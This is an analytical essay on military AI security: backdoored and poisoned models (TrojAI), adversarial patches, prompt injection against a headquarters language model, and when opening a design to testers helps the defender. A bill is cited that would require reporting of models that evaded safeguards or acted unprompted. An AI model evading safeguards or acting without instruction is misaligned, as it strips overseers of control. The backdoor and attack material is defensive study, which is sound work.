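The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office received some of GARD's results in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and digital noise (ClearanceJobs, *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI*, 2024). This is a modest claim, because even the best defences in the field still fail often.

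The handover gave the tools to people who could use them on military models, but it did not show that any fielded system had the flaws GARD had studied. A year later, DARPA was still looking for contractors to test attacks on AI in the field, through SABER.

### Public parts inside a secret system

A stand-in is more useful if the secret system is built from it. Dahlgren suggests the Pentagon could start from an open model that anyone can inspect and attack, then have contractors adapt it with classified information. The military already builds on ordinary open-source software in this way.

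Some flaws pass from a public model to models built on it. Reese and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a backdoor in an image classifier survived retraining for a new task. If outsiders found such a backdoor in a public model, a contractor who had built on that model would know what to look for.

Inspection is also easier when a model was adapted from a public one. In TrojAI, backdoors were much easier to detect when the organisers had adapted a known clean model, because a team could subtract the original weights and examine only the differences. An inspector could do the same with the drone's detector, provided that the original was clean. A backdoor already in the public model might barely show up in the subtraction.

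Outsiders can also test the services that supply models and data without the Pentagon's cooperation. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz got into other customers' private AI files on a platform run by the software company SAP, and found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Other researchers noticed that some of the pictures in large public collections are hosted on expired web domains. Someone who buys such a domain can change the pictures that developers later download.

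These flaws were in real services, so nobody had to ask whether a stand-in was realistic. An outsider can warn every developer about them at once, but only the drone's developer knows whether it downloaded anything from those services, and so whether the warning mattered to that weapon.

### What a stand-in leaves out

Stand-ins are best at revealing weaknesses that a whole class of models shares. TrojAI's teams kept finding clean models that behaved as if they had backdoors. These models had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit almost as easily as a planted trigger. A detector trained mostly on footage of roads might similarly miss a truck in a field. Outsiders could discover this tendency with public pictures, and the drone's owner could then check for it.

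Outsiders could not work out how bad the problem was on the drone itself. A patch might lower a public detector's score for a truck from 0.87 to 0.55. If the drone alerts its operator at 0.5, the truck still appears on the screen, but if the threshold is 0.6, it disappears. The patch may also blur at the drone's usual height, as RAND's did. The developer may have trained the drone's detector on similar patches, or may have no footage of that type of truck. Outsiders would need to know the threshold, the camera and the training data to tell these cases apart.

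A partial solution is to send the test to the secret model, as was done for TrojAI's leaderboard. NIST ran other people's programs on models that those people never saw. The Pentagon could similarly copy a published backdoor detector onto a classified computer, run it on the drone's real weights and send nothing back. NIST also required official entries to be able to retrain themselves on a new set of similar models. The Pentagon could therefore train clean and backdoored versions of the drone's model, let the backdoor detector adjust to them, and then test the fielded version.

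This arrangement would reveal much less than a review by outsiders, but it would still carry risks. A stranger's program might be malicious, so NIST ran each entry in an isolated virtual machine and blocked outgoing connections. It did return scores and logs to the teams, which could leak information about the hidden models. Its evaluators found that entries did not do significantly better on the main withheld set than on the holdout, so the teams they studied don't seem to have learned much from repeated attempts. But those teams were trying to win a contest, and a spy would try harder to extract information.

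Keeping the results secret would also stop the program's developers from improving it, because they would never learn when it missed a backdoor or raised a false alarm. Somebody inside would have to determine whether each alarm was real, so the owner would still need skilled people with access to the design.

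## Do the flaws that testers find get fixed?

Finding a flaw makes a weapon safer only if somebody fixes the flaw or changes how forces use the weapon. Little is public about whether this happens with military AI models. More is public about ordinary weapons software, which engineers understand much better than trained models. Testers of that software have often found serious flaws and later found the same flaws again.

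### One flaw in twenty

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (October 2018) describes cyber tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. In nearly all the major programmes that reached operational testing, testers found flaws that could stop a mission, often easily. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Several teams could look up passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults after installing commercial or open-source software.

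GAO describes one programme that had corrected one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment when testers returned. The testers used the others to take control of the system. Officials said they had worked out a solution but that it was never put in place because of a contractor's error. Testers of another system exploited ten flaws from earlier assessments, and hackers found old flaws still open in the F-15's data box. GAO warns that its examples do not apply to all weapons, so one in 20 is not the Pentagon's overall repair rate.

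Some officials doubted the results. Staff on one programme objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that the extra information helps to make up for an enemy's greater time and money. One team had only 41 hours with its system. The reply is convincing for these tests, since most of the teams' tools and techniques were simple. The objection would be stronger if testers had needed a model's weights to fool a well-defended detector.

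Other officials were confident about systems that nobody had tested. They pointed to the security controls they had installed, but testers routinely defeated controls that were set up badly.

GAO accepted that there can be valid reasons to delay a fix. Staff on one programme were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but testing a patch fully could take months. A faulty patch that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft. Some deployed weapons must return to particular places to receive updates. These delays still leave weapons operating with known flaws.

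Secrecy also slows repairs by keeping flaws from engineers who could remove them from other weapons. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon typically classifies flaws in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher. The officials who assessed weapons across the department were not allowed to tell one programme about specific flaws in another, and some experts said designers repeated mistakes they had never heard about. One programme's staff couldn't learn about flaws in the systems their weapon connected to. GAO thought the fear of leaks was reasonable, given past thefts from defence contractors.

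### What has happened since

A later GAO audit found that some weapons contracts had unclear cybersecurity requirements or none, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. This affects repairs as well as designs, because a contractor has less reason to fix a weakness the contract doesn't mention.

Flaws are easier to fix when testers find them early. In 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* reported that only 4 of 19 programmes for rapid prototyping or fielding had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cyber assessments before moving to another stage of purchasing. The share fell to 21% from 25% (3 of 12) the year before, but one more programme would have reversed the fall, so the low level matters more than the trend. Fewer large conventional programmes also did their assessments on time than the year before.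 Repairs need staff too, and 37 of the 48 programmes GAO asked about their workforce reported cuts. One had lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced a third of those it lost.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has published more encouraging numbers. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 6 of 12 systems as survivable, meaning able to keep working under attack, against 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of the 12 would be rated survivable by chance about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of improvement. The 12 systems were also different from the earlier ones. Of the other six, four failed and two passed only in part, mainly because of cyber weaknesses.

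The office has also shrunk. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though it was back up to 45 by September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify any that had.

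The best evidence that testing leads to repairs comes from the headquarters that run US military operations. DOT&E sends red teams to attack their networks during exercises, then makes recommendations. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a review of fiscal year 2023, the headquarters "almost always" do better in later assessments. Several had become quicker to detect intruders and stopped more attacks at the edge of the network, though red teams that got inside still generally succeeded. DOT&E was describing the benefits of its own programme, and its detailed reports are classified. Still, the improvement is plausible because the testers come back, and a headquarters can probably change its own network faster than a weapons programme can change a missile.

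### What is a repair worth?

Security specialists have long disagreed about how much safer a program becomes when a flaw is fixed. If the program has a nearly endless supply of flaws, an enemy can find another, but if the supply is limited, each repair makes the next flaw harder to find.

Suppose testers repair 40 flaws in a program while an enemy secretly holds three that it found independently. If the program had 60 flaws, all equally easy to find, there is a 29% chance that the repairs removed all three of the enemy's. If it had 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 17,000, and the enemy would probably still have all three after the same 40 repairs.

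The answer depends on the rediscovery rate, the chance that two parties independently find the same flaw. If the enemy has a 5% chance each year of finding a flaw that testers have reported, and nobody repairs it, the enemy has a 40% chance of finding it within ten years. At 20% a year, the chance is 89%. A high rate favours quick repairs, but at a very low rate the owner might reasonably leave a minor flaw alone if repairing it would take months of testing.

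Researchers can count how often two honest finders report the same flaw, but they can't count the enemy's discoveries. An obvious flaw, such as a default password, will have many finders, while one that took an expert a year to find may have only one. An average rate therefore understates the value of fixing obvious flaws and probably overstates the value of fixing obscure ones. The testers in GAO's report who reused 19 old flaws are weak evidence of how often people find the same flaw independently, because they may have read the earlier assessment.

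Repairing a flaw can help the enemy. When the maker of a commercial component releases a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. If a weapon gets the patch six months later, its flaw is much easier to find in the meantime. Any military system built on public software faces this risk.

Finding a flaw also does more good when every affected programme learns of it. If the drone's engineers discover that a type of camera link can be hijacked, the Pentagon can tell every other programme that uses the link, so they can fix it too. The discovery is then useful even if no enemy would have looked for flaws in the drone.

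Fixing an AI model's error on a single altered picture does almost no good, because an enemy with a decent surrogate model will probably find another picture that fools it. The drone's owner has to fix a whole class of failures, such as trucks with patterned roofs or trucks on snow.

### Repairing a model

The usual repair, called adversarial training, is to retrain the model on examples of the attack. It can work well against a specific problem, and in RAND's radar test it undid nearly all the damage from simulated reflectors. But it protects poorly against types of attack that the training didn't include, and an enemy who learned of the repair would presumably try something other than reflectors.

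Retraining also costs accuracy. In the tests by Fenaux and colleagues, defending a model added 4.12 points of error on ordinary photographs. It saved 21.75 points under a strong transfer attack, if the attacker used the best surrogate in each case. If *p* is the share of pictures that an enemy alters, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall when:

21.75*p* > 4.12(1 − *p*)

Defending the detector lowers its average error only when *p*, the share of pictures the enemy has altered, is above about 16%. An enemy could hardly alter that many of the scenes a drone flies over, so a developer who looks only at the average error would leave the detector undefended. But the enemy will disguise the trucks that matter most. If the owner counts an error on an altered picture as ten times as bad as an error on an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%.

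Fixing an accidental blind spot has similar drawbacks. Suppose the detector finds 60% of trucks on snow and 90% of trucks elsewhere. The developer adds winter footage to the training data, and the new version finds 85% on snow but only 88% elsewhere. If 5% of the trucks that the drone films are on snow, the overall detection rate falls from 88.5% to just under 88%. The owner could keep both versions and load the new one for winter flights.

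The developer also has to notice the loss, and a drop from 90% to 88% would be hard to distinguish from chance without showing each version about 2,000 trucks. Fewer would be enough if both versions processed the same footage. If a programme tested the new version only on snow, that version would look like a clear success.

Another option is to put a filter in front of the model to reject suspicious inputs. This doesn't reduce accuracy except when the filter rejects a harmless input. But Nasr and colleagues found that filters did badly against attackers who adapted to them. Removing a backdoor planted in training is also hard, since TrojAI's best repairs of language models left most triggers working.

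A second sensor may be more promising for the drone, because a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may do nothing to a thermal one. Suppose the camera's detector finds 90% of trucks, a thermal detector finds 80%, and the operator gets an alert if either one finds a truck. If their errors are independent, the pair finds 98%. If a pattern cuts the camera's rate to 10%, the pair still finds 82%. But false alarms nearly double if each detector raises them equally often. The errors also may not be independent, because both detectors could miss a truck under trees, and an enemy who knows about the thermal camera can try to hide the engine's heat too.

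### Using a system with a known flaw

A commander who knows about a flaw can often work around it before anyone fixes it. Suppose there is an even chance that a truck is on a road, and a drone with a truck detector flies over without an alert. If the detector finds 90% of trucks, the chance that one is there drops to 9%. If the road is covered in snow, where the detector finds only 60% of trucks, the chance is still 29%. A commander who didn't know this would trust both results equally, but one who did could have an analyst watch the video or send a patrol.

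The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, already runs a programme that develops new tactics and procedures to make up for shortcomings in other existing systems. After its tests showed how radio-borne cyber attacks could affect the transponders that identify friendly aircraft, the office worked with operators on updated tactics as well as technical fixes.

Such workarounds depend on the warning reaching the people who need it. In 2018 some operators lacked the clearances to read about the flaws in their own systems, and some Navy ships had nowhere to receive or store highly classified information. If the drone's blind spot were Top Secret, its operator might never be told about it. The owner could instead give operators a rule at a lower classification, such as "don't rely on the detector over snow", without explaining the cause.

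Restrictions make a system less useful, and an enemy who notices that the drones stop flying after a snowfall can guess why. Restrictions also lose their effect when there are too many. In one of GAO's cases, an intrusion detection system correctly flagged the testers, but it showed a warning so often that operators had stopped paying attention. A commander with 40 cautions about one drone might ignore them too.

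### Can AI tools find and fix the flaws?

In May 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that it was deploying Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to find and patch software flaws across the US government. According to CNA, Anthropic had given selected organisations access for defensive work and said that the model could detect decades-old vulnerabilities. The Pentagon was meanwhile removing Anthropic's other products, after declaring the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use them. Michael expected similar models from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

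Tools like this could relieve a shortage of experienced testers. DOT&E reported in 2023 that the Pentagon's red teams had lost many of their most experienced members and would take years to recover. In its fiscal year 2019 summary, *Cyber Assessments*, DOT&E had already urged the Pentagon to employ more academic experts and described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and hostile states. An AI tool needs no security clearance, although officials have to approve it for classified networks. US Cyber Command has set up a task force with the NSA to work out how to run commercial models there safely, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

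But the tools replace only part of what outside testers do. Michael spoke of hardening networks, and a tool that checks code for errors will not necessarily reveal that a detector misses trucks on snow, since no line of code is wrong. The programme office would also decide where to point the tool and what to do with the results. One office left 19 of 20 flaws in place even though it knew about them. If a tool finds 20 flaws a month and the engineers can test and install only five repairs, the backlog grows by 15 a month, and each unrepaired flaw on the list is information an enemy could steal. A tool that writes patches would help, but somebody would still have to check that they are safe to fly with.

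Attackers can use the same tools. Michael said that AI lets people find and patch flaws faster but also exploit them faster. Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within 6 to 24 months, and OpenAI has since announced models with similar abilities. The owner of a secret program has an advantage because it can run the tools on source code that the enemy doesn't have, but both sides can search the code of any public components.

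If both sides do search the same code with similar tools, rediscovery should become more common, making delays in repair more dangerous. With a 5% yearly chance of rediscovery, the enemy has about a 2.5% chance of finding a flaw left open for six months. If AI tools raised the yearly chance to 50%, the six-month chance would rise to about 29%. This would harm a weapons programme that needs months to test a patch much more than a web company that can patch within days. AI tools may therefore help the Pentagon's attackers more than its weapons engineers until testing and installing repairs gets faster.

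## When does opening a design help the defender more than the attacker?

Letting more people study a weapon's design helps if somebody acts on what they find, but it hurts if the enemy learns from it too. Since the early 2000s, scholars have tried to work out when the benefit outweighs the harm. Most of them were thinking of commercial software or published research, so their answers need adjusting before they apply to a drone.

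### Anderson's theorem

Supporters of open-source software were saying that public code makes flaws easier to find and fix, while companies that kept their code secret replied that it makes flaws easier to exploit. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that both effects are real and, under ideal conditions, cancel out, so opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

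He started from the observation that testers find the easiest bugs first, so each new bug tends to take longer to find than the last. After *h* hours of testing and repair, a large program's failure rate is about *K*/*h*, where *K* depends on how good the program was to begin with. Suppose anyone without the design takes λ times as long to find each bug. Anderson's follow-up, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, estimates λ at 3 to 5 for mature software.

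The table gives the average number of hours an attacker would need to find a flaw after testers have spent 10,000 hours on the program, with λ = 4 and *K* = 1.

| | Attacker has the design | Attacker lacks the design |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had the design | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Testers lacked the design | 2,500 | 10,000 |

Publishing the design to everyone and hiding it from everyone, including testers, both give 10,000 hours, which is the equivalence Anderson proved. Armed forces want the 40,000 hours they get when their testers have the design and the enemy doesn't. The worst result, 2,500 hours, comes from hiding the design from testers and then losing it to the enemy.

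Anderson did not expect the advantage of informed testers to last in commercial software. A few dozen employees may test a product with the source code, but tens of thousands of trial users then test it without the code, and their work soon outweighs the employees'. A drone has no such users, so its informed testers should matter for much longer. Publishing the design would give up this advantage but could make up for it by attracting more testers. If volunteers raised the total from 10,000 hours to 40,000, an enemy with the published design would need 40,000 hours too.

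Anderson said that the theorem holds only if there are many independent bugs, people find them at random, and somebody fixes each one immediately. He was replying to some readers who took it to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. He compared it to a theorem in economics, under which every sensible kind of auction raises the same amount of money. Real auctions raise very different amounts, but the auction theorem helps economists see which conditions to examine.

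Enemies, for instance, choose where to search. Volunteers mostly fix the faults that annoy them, while a hostile government can spend years on one dull component. Anderson's extreme example is a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand, and the chance that these include the attacker's bug is roughly one in a thousand. The drone's detector resembles this program, which is another reason for its testers to look for whole classes of failure instead of single altered pictures.

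Owners also don't fix every flaw immediately. According to a study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them. His own group once gave a company a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. He thought little might get done without the threat of eventual publication. Cleared outsiders cannot make that threat. If a weapons programme ignores their report, they can complain only to other people with clearances.

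Secrecy can also delay the discovery of flaws and make the consequences worse when they are found. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become "largely ineffective". The flaws were related, so finding one helped people find the next. Secret detectors trained for the same task could share flaws in the same way.

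### Pits and hidden cameras

Peter Swire, a law professor who had just served as the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, asked in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) why soldiers and programmers give opposite advice about secrecy. He imagined a householder who hides a pit in the path under leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but others will walk round it once they hear about it. An intruder can pass a hidden camera many times, however, without learning that it is there. Secrecy therefore lasts longer when attackers learn little from each attempt.

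Programmers distrust secrecy because hackers can easily probe the same software thousands of times and share what they learn. An enemy facing the drone learns more slowly. They can park trucks under different patterns and wait to see which ones the other side attacks, but an attack may come hours later or not at all, for reasons unrelated to the detector. If they capture a drone, though, they can probe its detector as often as they like.

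Swire's householder can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks. The drone's owner could do something similar by retraining the detector often, but a new version probably shares many of the old one's weaknesses.

Swire later turned this into a general model. His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help the attacker and the defender.

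| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source | Public domain |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing | Military and intelligence |

Swire put military secrets in the bottom right-hand corner for two reasons. Armed forces can tell who is on their side, so they can warn their own people without warning the enemy. They also have a chain of command that can order everyone to adopt a better defence. Disclosure is more useful when a system has many unconnected users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make them act.

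The chain of command has worked less well for weapons software, as GAO found in 2018, partly because classification kept programmes from learning about one another's flaws. Disclosing such flaws more widely inside the government would have helped the defenders a lot, and they would have belonged in the "information sharing" corner, where the sensible course is to tell a chosen group. Swire had predicted in an earlier paper that agencies would hide more than is good for security because they face no competitors.

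Swire's model treats secrecy as a matter of degree. *Security by Obscurity*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that what is kept secret matters more than how much, and that armed forces often have nothing like a cipher key to hide. A navy can't encrypt a troopship as it would a message, so it has to hide the route. The drone's owner can change some of its secrets, such as the flight plan and the alert threshold, as easily as a navy changes a route, but the weights are harder to change.

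### When there is no easy patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that lessons from software apply to AI. Their paper is about research that others might misuse, such as programs that generate fake news, not about opening a weapon to testers. In 2019, OpenAI had withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2, and people on both sides of the debate that followed borrowed terms from computer security.

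In their framework, attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication brings in people to work on a solution, a solution exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it. Publishing ordinary software flaws favors defenders on all these counts. A company can often write a patch in weeks and send it to every customer over the internet.

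Opening a design helps the defender less when flaws are hard to fix, as they are in locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had broken Clipper's access field nine years earlier, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Weapons are more like locks than like web browsers, since some have to go to a depot for an update.

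Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to be more like locks as well, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The point about social habits hardly applies to a truck detector, but the limits of retraining make such a detector hard to patch too.

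They also point out that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". A major power might steal the drone's design or build a good surrogate without help, and a small band of insurgents might not know how to use a file of weights. A mid-sized army or a well-funded militia would gain most. So even if the main enemy already has the design, the owner still has a reason to withhold it from everyone else.

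There is some direct evidence that publication speeds up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compares software flaws that were disclosed in full with those whose disclosure was limited. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. This supports keeping a list of the drone's flaws secret until they are fixed. It is weaker evidence about publishing a design, which shows an attacker where to search but doesn't identify the flaws.

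### A model with numbers

The factors in these theories can be combined in a small calculation. The model below is an illustration invented for this reference. Nobody has measured its quantities for a military system, and the values are guesses. It concerns one flaw that an enemy would like to exploit:

risk = (1 − *t*·*f*) × (*q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*)

- *t* is the chance that testers find the flaw.
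- *f* is the chance that finding it leads to a repair, or to a restriction that stops the flaw from mattering.
- *q* is the chance that the enemy has the design.
- *a* is the enemy's chance of success with the design, if the flaw is still there.
- *b* is the enemy's chance of success without the design.

The first bracket is the chance that the flaw survives testing, and the second is the enemy's average chance of exploiting a flaw that survives. Multiplying them assumes that all these events are independent.

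Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2. The developer's own staff find the flaw in testing 30% of the time (*t* = 0.3), and the enemy has a 30% chance of getting the design (*q* = 0.3). Bringing in cleared outsiders raises *t* to 0.5 but also raises *q* to 0.35, since more people could leak the design. Publication raises *t* to 0.7 and *q* to 1.

With cleared outsiders and *f* = 0.9, the flaw survives with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55. The enemy's average chance of success is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 0.41. The risk is 0.55 × 0.41, or about 0.23. The table gives this result and the others.

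| Conditions | In-house testing | Cleared outsiders | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner acts on most findings (*f* = 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Owner acts on few findings (*f* = 0.2) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Owner acts on most findings, and the enemy probably has the design anyway (*q* = 0.8 in-house, 0.85 with cleared outsiders) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Cleared outsiders are worth the extra chance of a leak if the owner acts on most findings, but not if it acts on few, because then their reports create a risk without removing many flaws. With the starting values, the break-even point is an *f* of about one-third. Publication beats in-house testing only when *f* is above 0.94, and it doesn't beat cleared outsiders even when the owner fixes everything.

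The result changes if the enemy is likely to get the design. With *f* = 0.9, publication is better than cleared review once *q* under cleared review passes about 0.56. If the enemy is certain to have the design, publication can't increase *a* or *q*, so the best arrangement is the one that finds and fixes the most flaws.

The answer also depends on how much secrecy holds the enemy back, which is the gap between *a* and *b*. At the starting values, secrecy removes three-quarters of the enemy's success. In the tests on well-defended image classifiers, it removed between half and nine-tenths, depending on how well the attacker guessed the defence. At nine-tenths (*b* = 0.08), with *f* = 0.9, the risks are 0.22 for in-house testing, 0.18 for cleared outsiders and 0.30 for publication. At one-half (*b* = 0.4), they are 0.38, 0.30 and 0.30. Cleared review and publication then carry the same risk,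 but cleared review is the safer choice because the owner can still publish the design later, whereas publication can't be undone.

Three of the guesses are especially questionable. The first is that the enemy's chance of finding a flaw is independent of the testers' chance. A flaw that testers find easily is probably easy for the enemy to find too, so the flaws that survive testing should be harder than average to exploit. The model therefore probably overstates the risk under every arrangement.

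Publication may also raise *f*, if Anderson is right that companies act when somebody embarrasses them. But even if publication tripled *f* from 0.2 to 0.6, the risk would fall from 0.69 to 0.46, which is still higher than the 0.36 for in-house testing by an owner who rarely fixes flaws.

The value of 0.7 for *t* may also be too high. Skipjack attracted two groups of leading cryptographers at once, but TrojAI drew fewer outsiders than its organisers had hoped. If publication raised *t* only from 0.3 to 0.4, the risk with *f* = 0.9 would be 0.51, nearly twice that of in-house testing.

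The model leaves out some drawbacks of opening a design. An enemy can copy a published design as well as attack it, and the weights may reveal private training data. The model also covers only deliberate attacks. A detector that mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one does harm even if no enemy is involved, and outside testers might find that fault too.

### Four systems

The same calculation gives different answers for different systems, mainly because an enemy can get at some more easily than others. In the table, *a* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.9 for every system, and *t* is the same as before.

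| System | What changes | In-house testing | Cleared outsiders | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone detector | Nothing | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Expendable munition | *q* = 0.8 in-house, 0.85 cleared | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Surveillance software on a guarded server | *q* = 0.1 in-house, 0.15 cleared | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Commercial language model | *b* = 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The figure for publication is the same in every row because the enemy always has a published design, so only the value of the secret changes.

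**The drone detector.** The owner wants the drone back after each flight, and engineers can load a new model at base, so a high *f* is possible. The main uncertainty is how long the design will stay secret. Suppose the enemy has a 5% chance of extracting the weights from each drone it brings down. After 20 losses, the chance that it has them is 64%, which is above the threshold where publication becomes better than cleared review. Even then, the owner shouldn't necessarily publish, because other enemies may still lack the design. But the owner should prepare for the enemy to get the weights by having cleared outsiders test the detector against an attacker who has them.

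**The expendable munition.** If an army launches thousands of small flying weapons that find their own targets, some will fail to explode and fall into enemy hands within days. Secrecy is then like Swire's covered pit, most useful the first time. The owner has good reason to keep the design secret and use cleared testers before first use, but afterwards secrecy mostly excludes people who might help find its flaws.

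The model's favourable figure for publication here depends on the owner making repairs. If the owner acts on only a fifth of the findings, the risks are 0.64 for in-house testing, 0.64 for cleared outsiders and 0.69 for publication. Thousands of munitions in storage may be slow to update. Publication would also help armed groups that had not captured any of the weapons. A middle course would be to give the software to a larger group of vetted testers once the enemy has recovered some of the munitions, since that would raise *t* considerably and *q* only slightly.

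The case for secrecy is strongest for **surveillance software on a guarded server**. The enemy can't capture the system on the battlefield, and people under surveillance seldom learn which of their actions it noticed. In a comment on the blog of the security specialist Adam Shostack, Swire called surveillance the one clear area where "the entire game" is about keeping sources and methods secret. Repairs are also simpler because engineers only have to update one server.

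Cleared outsiders still do better than in-house staff in the model, and the figures may understate their value here. A soldier can see that a munition has missed, but a person wrongly flagged as a threat by the software may never find out and has nobody to tell, so the owner gets few reports of errors. Swire thought openness about government surveillance software, such as the e-mail monitor Carnivore, might be justified for reasons other than security.

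When a headquarters uses a commercial language model, an enemy can often open an account with the same company and experiment on a very similar model. Attackers can also do well without the design, as they did against Google's proprietary filter. The gap between *a* and *b* is therefore probably small, and secrecy about the model adds little protection.

The Pentagon cannot publish a company's weights, so "publication" here means choosing a model whose weights are already public. The risk model probably overestimates the benefit of doing so, because customers and researchers test commercial models every day, even without the weights. If this testing raised *t* to 0.6 for a closed model, the risk would be 0.34, close to the 0.30 for an open one.

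Most of the remaining danger comes from what the headquarters adds, such as its own documents and permission for the model to act on them, and no outsider tests these additions. Nobody has a reliable fix for instructions hidden in incoming text, so *f* depends largely on restrictions, such as barring the model from sending orders after it has processed messages from strangers. With *f* at 0.2, the risk is between 0.66 and 0.69 under all three arrangements, and the restrictions would help more than changing who does the testing.

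### Proposals

The defence case for open models is mostly about buying and maintaining AI, with security as one benefit among several. Dahlgren argued in 2024 that a supply of capable open models would keep the Pentagon from depending on a few large companies. He drew a comparison with a helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion. The Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper, because the bidder had not met its requirements for an open, modular design, and chose a company that offered the full technical data for maintenance. Weights play a similar role for an AI model, because a contractor without them can't easily retrain it or find out why its performance has drifted.

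This argument is about *f* in the model above. If only the original developer can repair a system, the owner has to wait for that developer even when outside testers have found a flaw. The argument doesn't require the Pentagon to publish anything, since the contractor can keep its adapted version secret. Dahlgren described his evidence as preliminary and wanted the Pentagon to start recording where it uses open models.

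Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been buying from companies that keep their best models closed, including OpenAI and Google. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their models on classified networks.

Officials are also trying to improve their own testing. In March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness" for a project called Mystic Depot. The harness is software that connects to any supplier's model and runs tests the government has defined. It must support adversarial tests and monitor models continuously. Companies must also supply methods for writing benchmarks at unclassified, secret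 and top secret levels, using open models to set a fair baseline.

This could raise *t* without raising *q* much, because the government could run the tests on its own premises. The notice calls for benchmarks that are hard to game, which gives officials a reason to keep the questions secret. Outsiders then couldn't check whether the questions are good. The adversarial part of the harness probably matters more than the scores, since a fixed test doesn't adapt the way an enemy will.

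The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon test models before it awards a contract and keep testing them once they are in use. The proposal would add $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, bringing the total to $20 million, a tenth of the maximum value of one of the 2025 contracts. According to the memo, open models may be easier to test because evaluators can see more of them, but they may also be more exposed to poisoned data.

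It proposes that a team inside the Pentagon's AI office attack the models, on the grounds that outside companies can't fully reproduce the department's knowledge of missions and classified threats. That is a real advantage. But the team would belong to the office responsible for getting the department to adopt AI, and the record of secret reviews suggests that testers may overlook problems their employer would rather not examine. Adding a few cleared outsiders from elsewhere would reduce that risk at little cost.

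In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to Vincent, the bill would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions, to tell the Pentagon about their security measures, who can access their models' weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being told to. The companies would have to certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

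The bill would also give a company 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. The seven days would start when the company discovers that the problem is "material", so it could delay its report by taking weeks to decide whether the problem qualifies. The $100 million threshold might also exclude a small firm that supplies the drone's detector, even though the detector could matter more in a battle than an office chatbot.

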